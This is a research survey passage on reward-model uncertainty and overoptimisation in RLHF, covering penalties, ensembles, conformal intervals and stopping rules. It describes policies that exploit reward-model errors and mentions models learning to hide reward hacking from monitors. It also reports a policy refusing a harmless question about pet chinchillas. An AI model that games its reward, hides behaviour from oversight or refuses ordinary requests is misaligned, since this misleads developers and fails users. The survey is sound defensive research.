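If the posterior is right, penalising uncertainty lowers reward on average. Suppose response A has posterior mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and response B has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. If the penalty is large enough that B is chosen over A, expected reward falls by one point. Adding a KL penalty on the policy does not change this, because the objective still depends on the reward only through its expected value.

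A risk-averse developer might accept B's lower expected reward. B may be the better choice if a terrible answer does more harm than an excellent one does good.

The other reason to penalise uncertainty is distrust of the model. A neural network trained to a single best fit may lack the shrinkage that a good prior provides, so its predictions can resemble the raw estimates in the table. Subtracting two standard deviations of the error from each raw estimate raises the true reward at n = 1,000 from 0.5 to 3.0, close to the 3.2 from posterior means. The penalty works here because the developer knows which estimates have large errors. It won't help if the model's uncertainty doesn't identify those estimates.

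### The size of the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from distrust. Let p be the reward model's distribution for the reward r of one response, and let τ be the coefficient of the KL penalty. An imagined adversary replaces p with a worse distribution q, but pays a cost of τ times the KL divergence of q from p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

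min over q of {E_q[r] + τ KL(q ‖ p)} = −τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

The minimising q is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/τ). If p is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, then q is Gaussian with the same variance and mean m − v/τ. The adversary lowers the expected reward by v/τ and pays v/(2τ) to do so, which leaves

effective reward = m − v/(2τ).

With τ = 0.25, response A scores 3 − 1/0.5 = 1, and response B scores 2 − 0.04/0.5 = 1.92. If both have equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy writes A about 55 times as often as B without the penalty, and B about 40 times as often as A with it.

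The same formula follows from risk aversion. It gives the certain reward that a developer with utility −exp(−r/τ) would value as much as the uncertain reward.

Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation in which uncertainty raises a response's score instead of lowering it. It treats exp(r/τ) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages this over p, which gives m + v/(2τ). Response A then scores 5 and B scores 2.08. Maximising plain expected reward gives no variance term. Bayes' rule alone therefore doesn't imply that a developer should penalise uncertainty.

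The derivation doesn't fix the size of the penalty either. It uses separate coefficients to limit how far the policy moves and to limit the adversary, which Hahami and colleagues set equal for simplicity. The formula also assumes that the uncertainty about the reward is Gaussian. Suppose eight ensemble members give a response a reward of 3 and two give it 0. With τ = 0.25, the Gaussian formula gives −0.8, lower than any member's prediction, while the exact expression gives 0.4.

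Some developers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. The choice matters because preference data don't determine the reward's offset. In the first section's example, responses a and c had variances of 0.5 and 1, and adding a constant to the kernel raised these to 10.5 and 11. The variances still differ by 0.5, so a variance penalty treats the two responses as before, but the gap between the standard deviations falls from 0.29 to 0.08, so a standard deviation penalty barely distinguishes them.

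The kernel also affects how far a penalised policy moves from the data. With the linear kernel fitted to scores at feature values of plus or minus 1, subtracting two standard deviations let the score rise without limit. A variance penalty with τ = 0.25 does impose a limit, but the penalised score, 0.99x − 0.0198x² at feature value x, peaks at x = 25, far beyond the data. Under the squared exponential kernel, the mean returns to zero and the penalty rises to 2 within a few length-scales, so the policy gains nothing by going that far.

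### Experiments with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true reward of many responses, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

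The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves closely followed

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL divergence.

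The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, the gold reward keeps rising by half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism is involved. A small share of responses with much larger errors would be enough to cause the fall, as in the best-of-n table.

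This design is convenient for testing penalties, but it provides little evidence about biased data. The pairs came from the initial policy, without deliberate gaps. The gold model's scores are also treated as the truth, so if it gives flattering responses higher scores, a proxy that learns to do the same counts as accurate.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on how much any method can gain from comparisons:

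gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. In the experiments, the peak gain was very close to linear in √log M, though for the smallest proxy a straight line in log M fitted almost as well. If the gain were proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

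The limit also applies to penalised rewards. A penalty can prevent the true reward from falling after it peaks, but it adds no information about which responses are good. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so it doesn't account for the information a kernel could provide about responses that nobody compared.

### Ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. The policy maximised either the mean of the five rewards, the lowest reward, or the mean minus a multiple of their variance. In some runs, the researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

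With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three rules beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain mean has no penalty, so much of the improvement probably came from averaging out the errors of individual proxies. The penalty helped with noisy labels, where the mean still led to overoptimisation but the two penalised rules did not.

With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

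These results also show that the formula v/(2τ) gives little practical guidance on choosing the variance weight. The best weight for best-of-n sampling was 0.5, which corresponds to τ = 1. With τ set to the KL coefficient of 0.01, the formula gives a weight of 50.

The five proxies shared a pretrained network and all their training data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the output head and the order of the data. Errors from the data or the pretrained network can therefore appear in all five. Suppose all five overrate a response by 2 points, with individual variations of standard deviation 0.2. The lowest of the five scores is still 1.77 points too high on average, and with τ = 0.25 the variance penalty removes only 0.08.

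Pretraining each member separately doesn't fully solve this problem. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which optimisation could still exploit all the members of such an ensemble at once. Hahami and colleagues cite the same study as finding that taking the lowest reward can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

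### Laplace and last-layer penalties

Yang and colleagues tested the gradient-kernel variance from Laplace's approximation on a low-rank adapter. The proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the gold model 7 billion. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose among them by the fitted reward, with or without a penalty for uncertainty.

Without the penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Yang and colleagues report considerable benefits from penalising either the standard deviation or the variance, and the variance penalty perhaps did slightly better at low KL divergence. The penalty grew with n, so larger searches were finding more uncertain responses. This is good evidence that penalising Gaussian process uncertainty can reduce overoptimisation, but only for best-of-n sampling with one small proxy and no deliberate bias.

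They also combined the method with ensembles, estimating the variance of the ensemble's mean as the sum of the members' variances divided by the square of the number of members. This assumes that the members' errors are independent. For five members, each with variance 1, the formula gives 0.2. If each pair of members had errors with a correlation of 0.8, which seems plausible for models trained on the same comparisons, the correct variance would be 0.84.

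Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, moved to reinforcement learning. Their uncertainty for a response with last-layer embedding e is b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where b sets the size of the confidence region and

M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

sums over every response in the preference data. This resembles the Bayesian linear head, but it uses the embeddings of single responses where the linear head uses the differences within pairs. That can hide missing information. Suppose a feature equals 1 in both responses of all 100 pairs. The comparisons contain no information about its weight, so the linear head leaves the weight's standard deviation at its prior value of 1. With λ = b = 1 and no other features, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives 0.07.

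In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, uncertainty rose during PPO as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries. But penalising uncertainty can change which responses the policy favours only if overrated responses are more uncertain than other responses to the same prompt. A rise in average uncertainty during training does not show that they are.

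Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and used GPT-4 together with human labellers to compare the policies' answers. They tested an ordinary penalty on each response and AdvPO, which penalises the uncertainty of the average reward difference between the policy's responses and a set of reference responses. Measuring uncertainty relative to the references removes the offset. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses; the rest are ties.

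| Comparison | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on each response, against ordinary PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO, against ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with the same references | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The third row best isolates the effect of penalising uncertainty, because both policies had the references. AdvPO won more often than it lost, but its lead on summaries was 16 points, compared with 57 points over ordinary PPO. Most of the 57-point lead probably came from the references, which Zhang and colleagues describe as high-quality for the summaries.

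AdvPO is less cautious than a penalty on each response because errors in different directions partly cancel in the average. For example, half of the policy's embeddings might differ from the references by one unit along one feature, and the other half by one unit along another. If M is the identity matrix, each response then has a standard deviation of 1, but the average has a standard deviation of 0.71. A policy that exploited a different error on every prompt could therefore receive only a small penalty.

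### Reward models that predict a distribution

More recent methods train the reward model to output a distribution directly. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use one head for the mean reward and another for its standard deviation, and train both on ordinary comparisons. The standard deviation is a learned output, not a posterior, as in the variance-aware models in the first section. They penalised uncertain responses while training a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and measured how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4o's.

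| Reward used in training | Steps before the peak | Highest win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single standard reward model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Mean of five models | 896 | 47.0 |
| Lowest of five models | 896 | 50.3 |
| Mean of five minus variance penalty | 896 | 47.8 |
| Method of Sun and colleagues | 960 | 54.7 |

The method that penalises uncertainty reached the highest win rate. Its performance began to fall later than that of the other methods, but it still fell. Without the penalty, the policy did about as well as with a standard reward model, so the penalty seems to account for the improvement. Training failed when the penalty was five times as strong.

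But it isn't clear that this penalty measures uncertainty. Sun and colleagues define the uncertainty of a response as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses. For two distributions with standard deviation 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal and 0.14 if the means are four points apart. With their penalty weight of 10, a typical response would lose about 10 points, while one with a predicted reward four points higher would lose only 1.4. Even if the high-scoring response had a standard deviation of 5, its overlap would be 0.53, so it would still lose only about half as much as the typical one. The penalty can therefore favour extreme scores instead of guarding against them. Penalising the predicted standard deviation directly would be closer to the other methods, but it worked less well.

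### Conformal intervals and a moving policy

Conformal prediction is meant to produce intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate, even if the prior or kernel is wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply it to a reward model that predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would receive. They hold out some rated responses and compute how far the model's predicted interval for each one must expand to contain the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, they expand the interval for every new response by the 900th smallest of these amounts.

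The guarantee requires the new response to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, as it is when all of them are drawn independently from the same distribution. The expansion needed to cover its rating is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the interval contains that rating with at least 90% probability.

Pan and colleagues assume this for responses that the policy writes during training, but they draw the held-out responses from the preference dataset. Unless the policy wrote those responses too, the assumption may fail before training begins. Optimisation then makes it fail, because optimisation is meant to change the distribution of responses. Suppose 1% of held-out responses are of an unsupported kind for which the intervals always miss. Overall coverage can still be 90% if coverage on the rest is 90.9%. If optimisation raises the share of unsupported responses to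 50%, overall coverage falls to about 45%.

Weighted conformal prediction, one of the paper's baselines, gives more weight to held-out responses that are more likely under the new distribution. In principle, it could adapt as the policy changes, since a developer can compute how much more likely the policy is than the reference policy to write a given response. But it would need far too much data. For best-of-12,500, nearly all held-out responses score too low to resemble a winner, so 10,000 of them would count for about as much as 1.6 equally weighted ones.

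Pan and colleagues use the interval width to shrink a response's reward toward the average for its group of responses to the same prompt. The shrinkage factor is

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the interval width. This has the same form as the posterior mean in the best-of-n table. In their illustration, a padded answer gets a reward of 20, and a good concise answer gets 8. Standard group-based training compares both with the group average of 9 and so discourages the good answer. A wide interval on the padded answer would reduce its influence, but only if the model assigns one. The quantiles describe how ratings vary, and for an unfamiliar response they are an extrapolation. The conversion from width to variance is also off, because it treats the full width of the interval as half the width, which makes a Gaussian variance four times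 too large.

In tests on held-out ratings, the 50% of responses with the narrowest intervals had smaller prediction errors than the responses selected by competing methods. On one safety dataset, the mean squared error was 0.013, against 0.042 for the next best method. But Pan and colleagues leave broader tests during policy training to future work, and acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals less reliable.

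### Penalties and biased preference data

Many uncertainty penalties assume that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Singha (2026) states this assumption explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The paper's method reduces the influence of rewards when the value estimates in an ensemble or the simulated annotators disagree. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, it cut incidents of reward exploitation by up to 93.6%.

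Biased preference data can break this assumption. The table applies the variance penalty with τ = 0.25 to three examples from the section on bias.

| Problem with the data | Average overestimate | Posterior variance | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No responses of this kind, for recorded reasons | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No responses of this kind, because of preferential sampling | 1.17 | 1 | 2 |
| 99 scores, all too high by 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

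Under preferential sampling, the penalty moves scores in the right direction but too far. For the shifted scores, it removes only 4% of the error. Lowering τ to 0.01 would remove all of that error but raise the penalty on the missing kinds of response to 50.

In the first row, the penalty causes a different problem. If the developer collected comparisons only for short answers, the reward model may be unbiased on long ones, but a penalty of 2 will steer the policy away from all but the most promising long answers. The policy then reproduces the selection bias in the data. Comparisons that include long answers would lower the variance and therefore the penalty, so the policy could use long answers where they are better.

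## Can the uncertainty say when to stop optimising?

A stopping rule limits how long the policy is optimised without changing the rewards it learns from, as a penalty would. One simple rule based on posterior uncertainty is to stop when the estimated improvement no longer outweighs the growth in its uncertainty. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on a language model, and the stopping point depends heavily on the kernel. The closest tested methods track how far the policy's responses have moved from their starting point, or how well the policy does on outside evaluations.

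### A lower bound on the gain

Suppose the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, the policy and the reference policy answer the same prompts. The gain is the average reward of the policy's answers minus the average reward of the reference answers. Each prompt's undetermined offset enters both averages, so it cancels. A Gaussian process reward model gives the gain a posterior mean m and a standard deviation s, and the developer computes the lower bound

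m − κs,

where the multiple κ sets the degree of caution. Training ends when the lower bound stops rising, and the developer keeps the checkpoint where it was highest. The table shows an invented run with κ = 1.

| Checkpoint | Estimated gain | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Lower bound if the kernel halves every deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
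| 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.45 |

The estimated gain rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the estimate would have no reason to stop. A developer who used the lower bound would stop at the third checkpoint, or at the fourth with a kernel that gives the same estimates but half the standard deviations.

Halving the deviations has the same effect as halving κ. The rule continues to the next checkpoint as long as the gain increases by more than κ times the increase in the deviation. In this run, the ratios of these increases are 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.43, so any κ between 0.8 and 2 leads to the third checkpoint. With κ = 1, the developer would still choose that checkpoint if every deviation were almost twice as large, but not if every deviation were more than 20% smaller. Comparisons from the sampled region cannot determine the right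 scale of the deviations for the new responses that optimisation produces.

Like a penalty, the rule worsens results if the posterior is correct. Stopping at the third checkpoint instead of the fifth loses 0.7 points on average. The rule also offers little protection against label bias, because the bias leaves the deviations small and training continues.

### Errors that do not average out

The deviation in the rule belongs to an average reward, and it can be very different from the average deviation of single responses. If n responses each have variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

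v (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With v = 1, this gives the following standard deviations for the average:

| Correlation between errors | 100 responses | 10,000 responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who plots the average uncertainty per response would see 1 in every row. That figure equals the uncertainty of the average reward only if the errors are perfectly correlated. Averaging over more responses cancels out independent errors but hardly affects shared ones.

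Optimisation can raise the correlation between rewards without changing the uncertainty of any single response. Early in training, the policy may produce different kinds of unfamiliar responses to different prompts. Later, it may add the same kind of padding to every answer, so that all the rewards depend on how much padding is worth. If the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, the standard deviation of the average reward over 100 responses rises about sevenfold, while the average uncertainty per response stays the same.

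The kernel sets these correlations. Suppose 100 responses lie so far from the data that each keeps its prior variance of 1, and any two of them are two units apart. Under a squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation of their average is 0.10 for a length-scale of 0.5, 0.38 for a length-scale of 1, and 0.78 for a length-scale of 2. A short length-scale is cautious for flagging single responses, because more of them look unsupported, but it can make the stopping rule less cautious, because errors assumed to be nearly independent mostly cancel in the average.

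The full calculation also includes the reference answers and their covariances with the policy's answers. With a Bayesian linear head it simplifies, because the gain depends only on e, the difference between the mean embeddings of the two sets of answers. The standard deviation of the gain is then √(eᵀH⁻¹e), where H is the matrix defined earlier. But if half of the policy's answers become much longer and the other half much shorter, the mean length does not change, and the linear head adds no uncertainty. This is correct if reward is linear in length, but if very long and very short answers are both bad, the policy has become worse without any warning.

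### Distance from the supervised model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an uncertainty-based stopping rule. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before predicting the reward. The model is trained to predict human choices from these vectors, with a penalty for retaining other information about the response.

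The method compares the policy's responses with those of the supervised model, which is the policy before reinforcement learning and so serves as the reference policy. It computes the mean μ and covariance matrix S of the supervised model's vectors. It then applies the Mahalanobis distance, which Graziani and Ngom used to test held-out predictions, to the vector z of a new response:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

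This distance gives more weight to a departure in a direction where the supervised model's responses vary little. The method treats their vectors as Gaussian, so the same chi-squared test applies. It flags a response if the probability of a D² at least as large is below 0.01. For vectors of 128 numbers, D² averages 128 and the threshold is about 168. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags.

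To see how the distance relates to Gaussian process uncertainty, suppose the preference data contain N comparisons, and both responses in each are independent draws from the supervised model. The difference between two independent draws has covariance 2S. If every comparison has weight w, the matrix H of the linear head is approximately λI + 2NwS. With enough comparisons, the first term becomes negligible, and the variance of the reward difference between a response at z and one at μ is

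(z − μ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − μ) ≈ D² / (2Nw).

The Mahalanobis distance is then proportional to the posterior standard deviation under a linear kernel, but the ratio between them depends on the amount of data. With w = 0.2, a response at the threshold of 168 has a standard deviation of 0.20 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.02 after a million, yet the test flags the same responses in both cases.

Miao and colleagues use a similar argument to show that subtracting the distance from the reward amounts to optimising a worst-case linear reward. Their derivation also takes the worst case separately for each response, although a single reward function should apply to all responses. This is equivalent to assuming the errors are perfectly correlated, as in the last row of the table above.

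The larger problem for biased data is the assumption that the comparisons come from the supervised model. For example, suppose the supervised model's answers vary independently in detail and length, each with variance 1. The developer has 10,000 comparisons, but the two answers in each pair always have the same length. One new answer is two units more detailed than average, and another is two units longer. Both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2, and the test flags neither. Under the linear head with λ = 1 and w = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.03 for the more detailed answer and 2 for the longer one. The distance depends on what the supervised model usually writes, which may be quite different from what annotators compared. In the experiments, the supervised models learned from ShareGPT conversations, while the reward models learned from Anthropic's existing preference data.

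MOP worked well as a warning in those experiments. In training runs with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues also had GPT-4 identify overoptimised responses by looking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content. The responses it identified had much larger distances than the others. These faults can be blatant. For example, one policy refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about keeping a chinchilla as a pet. The test therefore provides little evidence about subtler errors, such as a confident false statement in an otherwise normal answer.

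The result also depends on the reward model. In the internal features of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to overoptimised responses. Compression may make unusual responses easier to separate, but it could also discard a feature that never varied in the comparisons, in which case the distance would not reflect it.

Miao and colleagues trained a Llama 2 policy with 7 billion parameters against a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. On two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the stopped policy had a substantially higher win rate against the supervised model than a policy trained to the end. It also did better than a policy trained with a KL penalty. This is direct evidence that a distance-based signal can help choose a stopping point, but Miao and colleagues do not state what level of MOP triggered the stop or compare MOP with simpler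 rules, such as stopping when the win rate falls.

*InfoRM* (2024), the conference version of this work, used a different signal. It grouped the policy's responses into clusters and added up the distances from each cluster's centre to the nearest supervised response, weighted by cluster size. With a standard reward model, this signal jumped between steps 600 and 700 of training. According to the paper, the signal arrives with some delay and requires generating responses to test prompts.

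### A guarantee that needs to know the error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee for small simulated worlds with a finite number of states and actions. The paper describes a policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward is the inner product of this list with a list of rewards, so a policy is a point in space and a reward function is a direction. The paper measures the reward model's error as the angle θ between its direction and that of the true reward, after removing components that add the same amount to expected reward under every policy.

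Suppose a training step moves the policy at an angle φ to the reward model's direction. If that direction has length R, the predicted reward rises by R cos φ per unit of movement. The true reward may lie up to θ further away from the step, at an angle of φ + θ. It falls if this angle exceeds 90°, which can happen exactly when

cos φ < sin θ.

Training should therefore stop when the predicted gain per unit of movement falls below R sin θ. If the error is at most 10°, training can continue until this gain falls to 17% of its largest possible value. The limit is 50% for 30° and 87% for 60°.

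If θ is an upper bound on the error, the true reward cannot fall before the rule stops training. If the gain per unit of movement also shrinks steadily, as it does when training always takes the steepest available direction, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case. But if the developer sets θ too low, the policy may in the worst case overoptimise as much as it would without the rule.

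Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, random environments and decision trees. They made both the true rewards and the imperfect ones, so they could compute the angle between them. Further optimisation eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In about four out of five experiments, the true reward would not have fallen without the rule, so stopping early could only lose reward. The losses were smaller when the reward model was nearly right.

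Both this rule and the lower bound compare the growth in predicted reward with a measure of how far the policy has moved. A posterior over rewards could help estimate θ, but a guarantee against every possible error becomes very cautious when there are many dimensions. Suppose the reward model's direction has length 1, and the true reward differs from it by independent errors with standard deviation 0.1 in each of 100 dimensions. The combined error has a length of about 1 and is nearly at right angles to the reward model's direction, so θ is about 45° and the rule stops when the gain per unit of movement falls below 0.71. A developer who only required the gain from each step to exceed two of its own standard deviations would continue until the gain per unit of movement fell to 0.2.

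Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult, because the list describing the policy would need an entry for every possible next word after every partial answer. Karwowski and colleagues suggest approximating the list from samples, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. They also suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. A developer with such judgements can use them more directly, by checking whether the policy is still improving.

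### Stopping on outside evaluations

The simplest stopping rule is to test the policy at regular intervals and stop when its score falls. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) stop a run after two consecutive falls and keep the best checkpoint. They tested the rule in a simulator of a computing cluster that runs many training jobs at once. The simulator contains no language model and generates each job's scores from a formula. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, the score peaked 55–75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.1 to 0.3. In the other 40%, apart from noise, it rose until the end.

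EvalStop stopped 99.3% of the overoptimised runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimised. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimised runs, because the loss levelled off at similar times in healthy and overoptimised runs. EvalStop's reported false alarm rate is 1.5%, but this seems to count other kinds of training job as chances for a false alarm, since a rule that stopped every reinforcement learning run at a fixed point had a reported rate of 64.5% rather than the expected 100%. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%.

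Accuracy depended on the noise in the evaluations:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Overoptimised runs missed | Reported false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 30.4% | 14.0% |

These figures are probably optimistic for real training. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training records. In the simulated runs, the score also either falls clearly or keeps rising. If the score levels off in a real run, independent noise alone will make it fall twice in a row in one out of six sets of three evaluations, however small the noise is. Stopping on such a false alarm does little harm unless the policy would have improved again later.

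The evaluations are the larger cost. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned computation, while testing after every 15% saved 9.9% and after every 30% saved 0.7%. But human judgements may cost more than the computation they save. A developer would need about 2,200 judgements per checkpoint to distinguish a fall in win rate from 60% to 57% at two standard errors.

Bayesian uncertainty can reduce the amount of evaluation needed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends an evaluation once the posterior for the average score is narrow enough. Across nine settings, this cut the amount of evaluation by an average of 81.1% and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was smaller for yes-or-no results and for scores in the middle of the range, which include most win rates. The required precision was 0.05, so detecting a fall of three percentage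 points would take more data. Still, estimating an average score is easier than predicting the rewards of unfamiliar responses, because the data can be a random sample of the current policy's answers.

The right number of training steps for one run may not be right for another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited one. This step varied considerably between repetitions of the same training recipe. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five others, the average error was 23.5%. A simulator fitted to smaller runs reduced this error to 11.3%. The rewards came from automatic tests with deliberate flaws, so the timing could behave differently with a learned reward model.

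The stopping rules differ in the mistakes they tend to make and in what they cost:

| Rule | Likely false alarm | Likely missed case | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound on the gain | Good answers of a kind missing from the data | An error that many labels share | Computing covariances between answers |
| MOP | Good answers unlike the supervised model's | Bad answers that resemble the supervised model's | Training an InfoRM reward model |
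| Limit on the angle | A run in which the true reward would have kept rising | An error larger than the assumed angle | Lost reward |
| Two falling evaluations | Noise in the scores | A fault that the evaluators like or overlook | New judgements at every checkpoint |

The lower bound and outside evaluations have different weaknesses, so a developer could combine them by using the lower bound, which needs no new labels, to decide when to pay for an evaluation. In the invented run, the bound first falls at the fourth checkpoint, where the predicted gain is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. An evaluation that measures this gain on the same scale with a standard error of 0.2 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2. If the measured gain is also close to 2.0, the new lower bound is about 1.8, and training can continue. If the measured gain is 1.0, the developer has found an error of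 about one point in the reward model. Evaluations can also reveal label bias if the evaluators do not share the annotators' bias. Label bias would never make the bound fall, so the developer would also need to run a few evaluations at fixed times to catch it.

A stopping rule also puts less optimisation pressure on the uncertainty than a penalty does, because a penalty rewards the policy for finding bad responses to which the reward model gives low uncertainty. Deng and colleagues mention a similar problem with monitors for reward hacking. When the monitor's output becomes part of the reward, models may learn to hide the behaviour. If the developer uses the uncertainty only to choose a checkpoint, the policy never trains against it, although choosing among many runs would bring back some of the problem.

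### Early stopping or a KL penalty

A developer can also limit optimisation with a KL penalty. In an idealised case, this is the same as early stopping. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(0.1 × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After 40 steps, the policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(4 × reward). This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with τ = 0.25. Training for more steps is equivalent to using a weaker penalty.

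Real training changes network weights that affect many responses at once, so the two methods can lead to different policies. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score, so the proxy score was a larger overestimate for the penalised policies. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

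MOP-based stopping outperformed a KL penalty, which suggests that the equivalence doesn't always hold or that the penalty was not at its best strength, though Miao and colleagues did try penalties from 0.0001 to 1.0 and adjusted them by hand. In a simulated experiment with 25% label noise, *InfoRM* found that raising the penalty made training more stable at first, but that values above 0.001 considerably reduced final performance. Finding the right strength requires a separate run for each value, while a single run without a penalty produces a series of checkpoints to choose from. With a penalty, however, training settles by itself, so a developer who cannot evaluate often is less likely to miss the best point by a wide margin.

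Neither method accounts for where the preference data lie. The KL divergence measures how much response probabilities have changed, and a small change can be enough to favour unsupported responses. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 3.6 for n = 100. (Reinforcement learning typically uses much more for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one doesn't transfer to the other.) Yet in the first section's example, best-of-100 returned an unsupported response 99 times in 100. A policy could also move much further with little risk, by giving more detailed answers of a kind that annotators have compared thousands of times. The lower bound can distinguish these two cases if the kernel does. A developer could therefore train with several KL penalties and use the lower bound to choose among the resulting policies, as among the checkpoints of a single run.
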